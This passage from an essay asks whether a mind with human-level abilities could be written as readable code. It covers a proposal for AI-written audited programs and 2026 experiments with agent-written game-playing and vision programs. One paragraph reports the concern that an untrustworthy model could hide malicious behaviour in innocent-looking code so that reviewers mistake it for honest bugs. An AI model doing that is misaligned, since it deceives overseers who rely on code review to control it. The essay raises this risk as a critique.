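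3. Automatic tests, simulations and other AI systems look for faults in the change, and people review it.
4. If the change passes, it goes into the program, and the model starts on the next one.

Under the proposal, the powerful model stays in the laboratory, which releases only the audited program. Supporters also prefer many specialised programs that work together over one autonomous general agent.

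They think readable code would be safer because developers find out what a trained network can do mostly by testing it, and tests can miss things. A reviewer who finds a function for fighting people in readable code can delete it before anyone switches the robot on, so nobody can trick the robot into using it.

The best precedent is the chess program Stockfish. It was far better than any person before it adopted a neural network in 2020. By then, it had gained more than 700 rating points through automatically tested changes, while its code stayed about the same length. XCON's rules, by contrast, multiplied until people struggled to maintain them.

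The proposal roughly estimates that a whole mind would take 100 million lines of code, about as many as it gives for Apple's macOS. It assumes ten lines for each concept, and someone who learned one concept a minute, day and night, would have about 10 million by the age of twenty. A reviewer who checked 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read the code, so a large company could pay enough people to read all of it once. Understanding how the parts affect one another would be much harder, as Thórisson found with only eighty modules.

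Readers raised the more serious difficulty that an untrustworthy model could hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, as programmers compete to do in the Underhanded C Contest. The model could make the hidden fault look like an honest mistake, so reviewers would have to catch every bug, and no program can do that for all possible code. One reader suggested strict rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require a checkable limit on how often a loop repeats and ban functions that call themselves. Such rules would help, but the proposal also adopts the working assumption that people can neglect deep deception by the model, which is a strong assumption when the model wrote the code they are checking.

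The proposal's supporters also tested a small prototype that combined small networks for petals and for the centre of a flower to recognise one kind of flower in photographs. It was right 76% of the time on a balanced set of images, where guessing would score 50%, while a small network trained in the usual way scored 92%. Another reader wanted a demonstration with text instead, such as a plain-code version of a small language model that tells children's stories.

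### Palm trees and Breakout

Many people expect written programs to fail on images. In another LessWrong discussion, a former robotics developer challenged anyone who disagreed to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph. The program receives the photograph as millions of numbers, and the developer thought that any function that could reliably count the trees from them would itself be a mass of numbers that nobody could read. Someone else replied that symbolic AI might become very effective once AI writes it, especially where examples are scarce. For instance, they thought programming in Newton's laws would work better than training a network on 10,000 observations of the planets.

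Experiments in 2026 gave both of them some support. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) describes asking the coding agent Codex to write a program for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Codex was not allowed to train a neural network. It tried out the controls, worked out which of the game's 128 bytes of memory held the positions of the ball and the paddle, and wrote a rule to predict where the ball would land:

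$$x_{\text{landing}} = x + v_x \cdot \frac{h}{v_y}.$$

Here $x$ is the ball's horizontal position, $h$ is its height above the paddle, and $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its sideways and downward speeds. If the ball is 60 pixels up and each step moves it 3 pixels down and 2 to the right, it will land in 20 steps, 40 pixels to the right. If a wall is 25 pixels to the right, the program reflects the path, and the ball lands 10 pixels to the right of where it started.

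An early version got stuck at 387 points because it kept returning the ball along the same path without hitting new bricks. Codex examined a video and a record of the last few dozen steps, then added a rule to aim slightly off-centre after a long time without points. That raised the score to 507. The paddle was also running too far ahead of fast, low balls, and a separate rule for those raised the score to 839. Codex then made the paddle return to its normal aim as the ball came close, and corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. With these changes, the program scored 864, the maximum. It reached 864 again after Codex adapted it to use only the screen image.

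Weng then had Codex work unattended on 57 Atari games, with 342 runs. On a scale where 1 matches a human player, the programs that used screen images had a median score of 0.81 after about 9.7 million steps of play. Two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for training networks, reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million. The written programs were clearly ahead after one million steps, but this comparison leaves out the computation Codex needed to read logs and write code.

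The trained networks were much stronger at some games, such as Video Pinball and Road Runner. Codex did worst on games like Montezuma's Revenge, which require long-term planning. Its best program there scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 actions, largely without reacting to the game.

Programs like these are usually short. The most elaborate ones in *RevengeBench* (2026), which uses agent-written programs for five other games, have about 500 lines. Much of the code is old-fashioned symbolic AI. In the champion programs that *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) examined, plain rules made up at least 47% of each model's decision-making code. Programs that relied less on rules tended to do somewhat better.

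Written programs also do well at some kinds of control and reasoning. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), agents wrote rules for controlling simulated fluids, and these rules matched or beat the best trained network in 10 of 13 tasks. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a fairly small language model wrote programs to play 16 one-player text games. The programs scored 0.870 on average, against 0.844 for the much stronger GPT-5.2 playing the games directly, and they cost almost nothing to run. Two-player games are harder for this approach because a program often has to search ahead while it plays.

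The palm-tree challenge still stands for most images. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, asked coding agents to write programs that outline organs, tumours and other structures. On two-dimensional images, the best programs without neural networks reached 82% of a specialist trained network's score. When the agents could also write and train networks, they reached 99%. So the agents did better by writing a learner, the approach Turing proposed. On three-dimensional scans, the programs without networks did slightly better, because the agents had only eight hours on an ordinary processor to train a network.

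### Is it design if the author was trained?

Codex's Breakout program doesn't count as direct programming, because no person wrote its rules. It would count if a person had typed the same lines, even though its rules would be just as readable and it would still be unable to learn while it plays. How a system was made is therefore a separate question from what the system is. The fact that Codex's language model was trained also doesn't do much to settle whether the program itself is learned, since human programmers learn their trade too, and nobody calls their programs learned for that reason.

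How much of the design the author knew before starting matters more. Huang and Xiao tested this with an unpublished dungeon game. Programs that the models wrote in one go cleared at most 27% of the test games on average. When GPT-6 Astra could play and experiment first, its programs cleared 97.9%. This is still design in the ordinary sense, since engineers also test their work. But GPT-6 Astra found much of the design by trial and error, so its success doesn't demonstrate the foresight that, according to the objection, no programmer can have.

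A neural network can also be written or trained. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes getting OpenAI's Astra to write the parameters of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has two layers of 32 units between its 784 inputs and 10 outputs, for a total of 26,506 parameters. Astra's versions recognised 49.6% of the digits on average, doing well on 0s and 1s and badly on 9s. The same network trained on 60,000 examples recognised 96.7%. The written networks in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) scored between 21% and 28% on small colour photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

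At one number a second, anyone could copy out the trained network's 26,506 numbers in a working day. A network using the copied numbers would recognise 96.7% of digits, but the copyist would not have designed it, because it took training to find those numbers. The same could be true of a program with the full range of human intellectual capacities, so a complete listing of one would not show that anyone could have written it without a learning process.

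Many systems combine designed and learned parts. Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the coding agent Claude Code is not purely a language model, because leaked code shows a 3,167-line component in the style of classical symbolic AI. This is evidence that handwritten code is still useful, but the agent also depends on a trained language model.

The objection's second premise also applies to an AI author, because it can't list future kinds of art and technology any more than people can. In Huang and Xiao's work, GPT-6 Astra's best program for the strategy game StarCraft II, developed against the strongest computer opponent, won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. But programs it developed against a weaker opponent won at most one game in six against the strongest, and once finished, they couldn't improve without their author. A written-out mind would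 have the same trouble with anything people invented after its last revision. In practice, a finished design with the full range of human intellectual capacities would have to include a way to learn.
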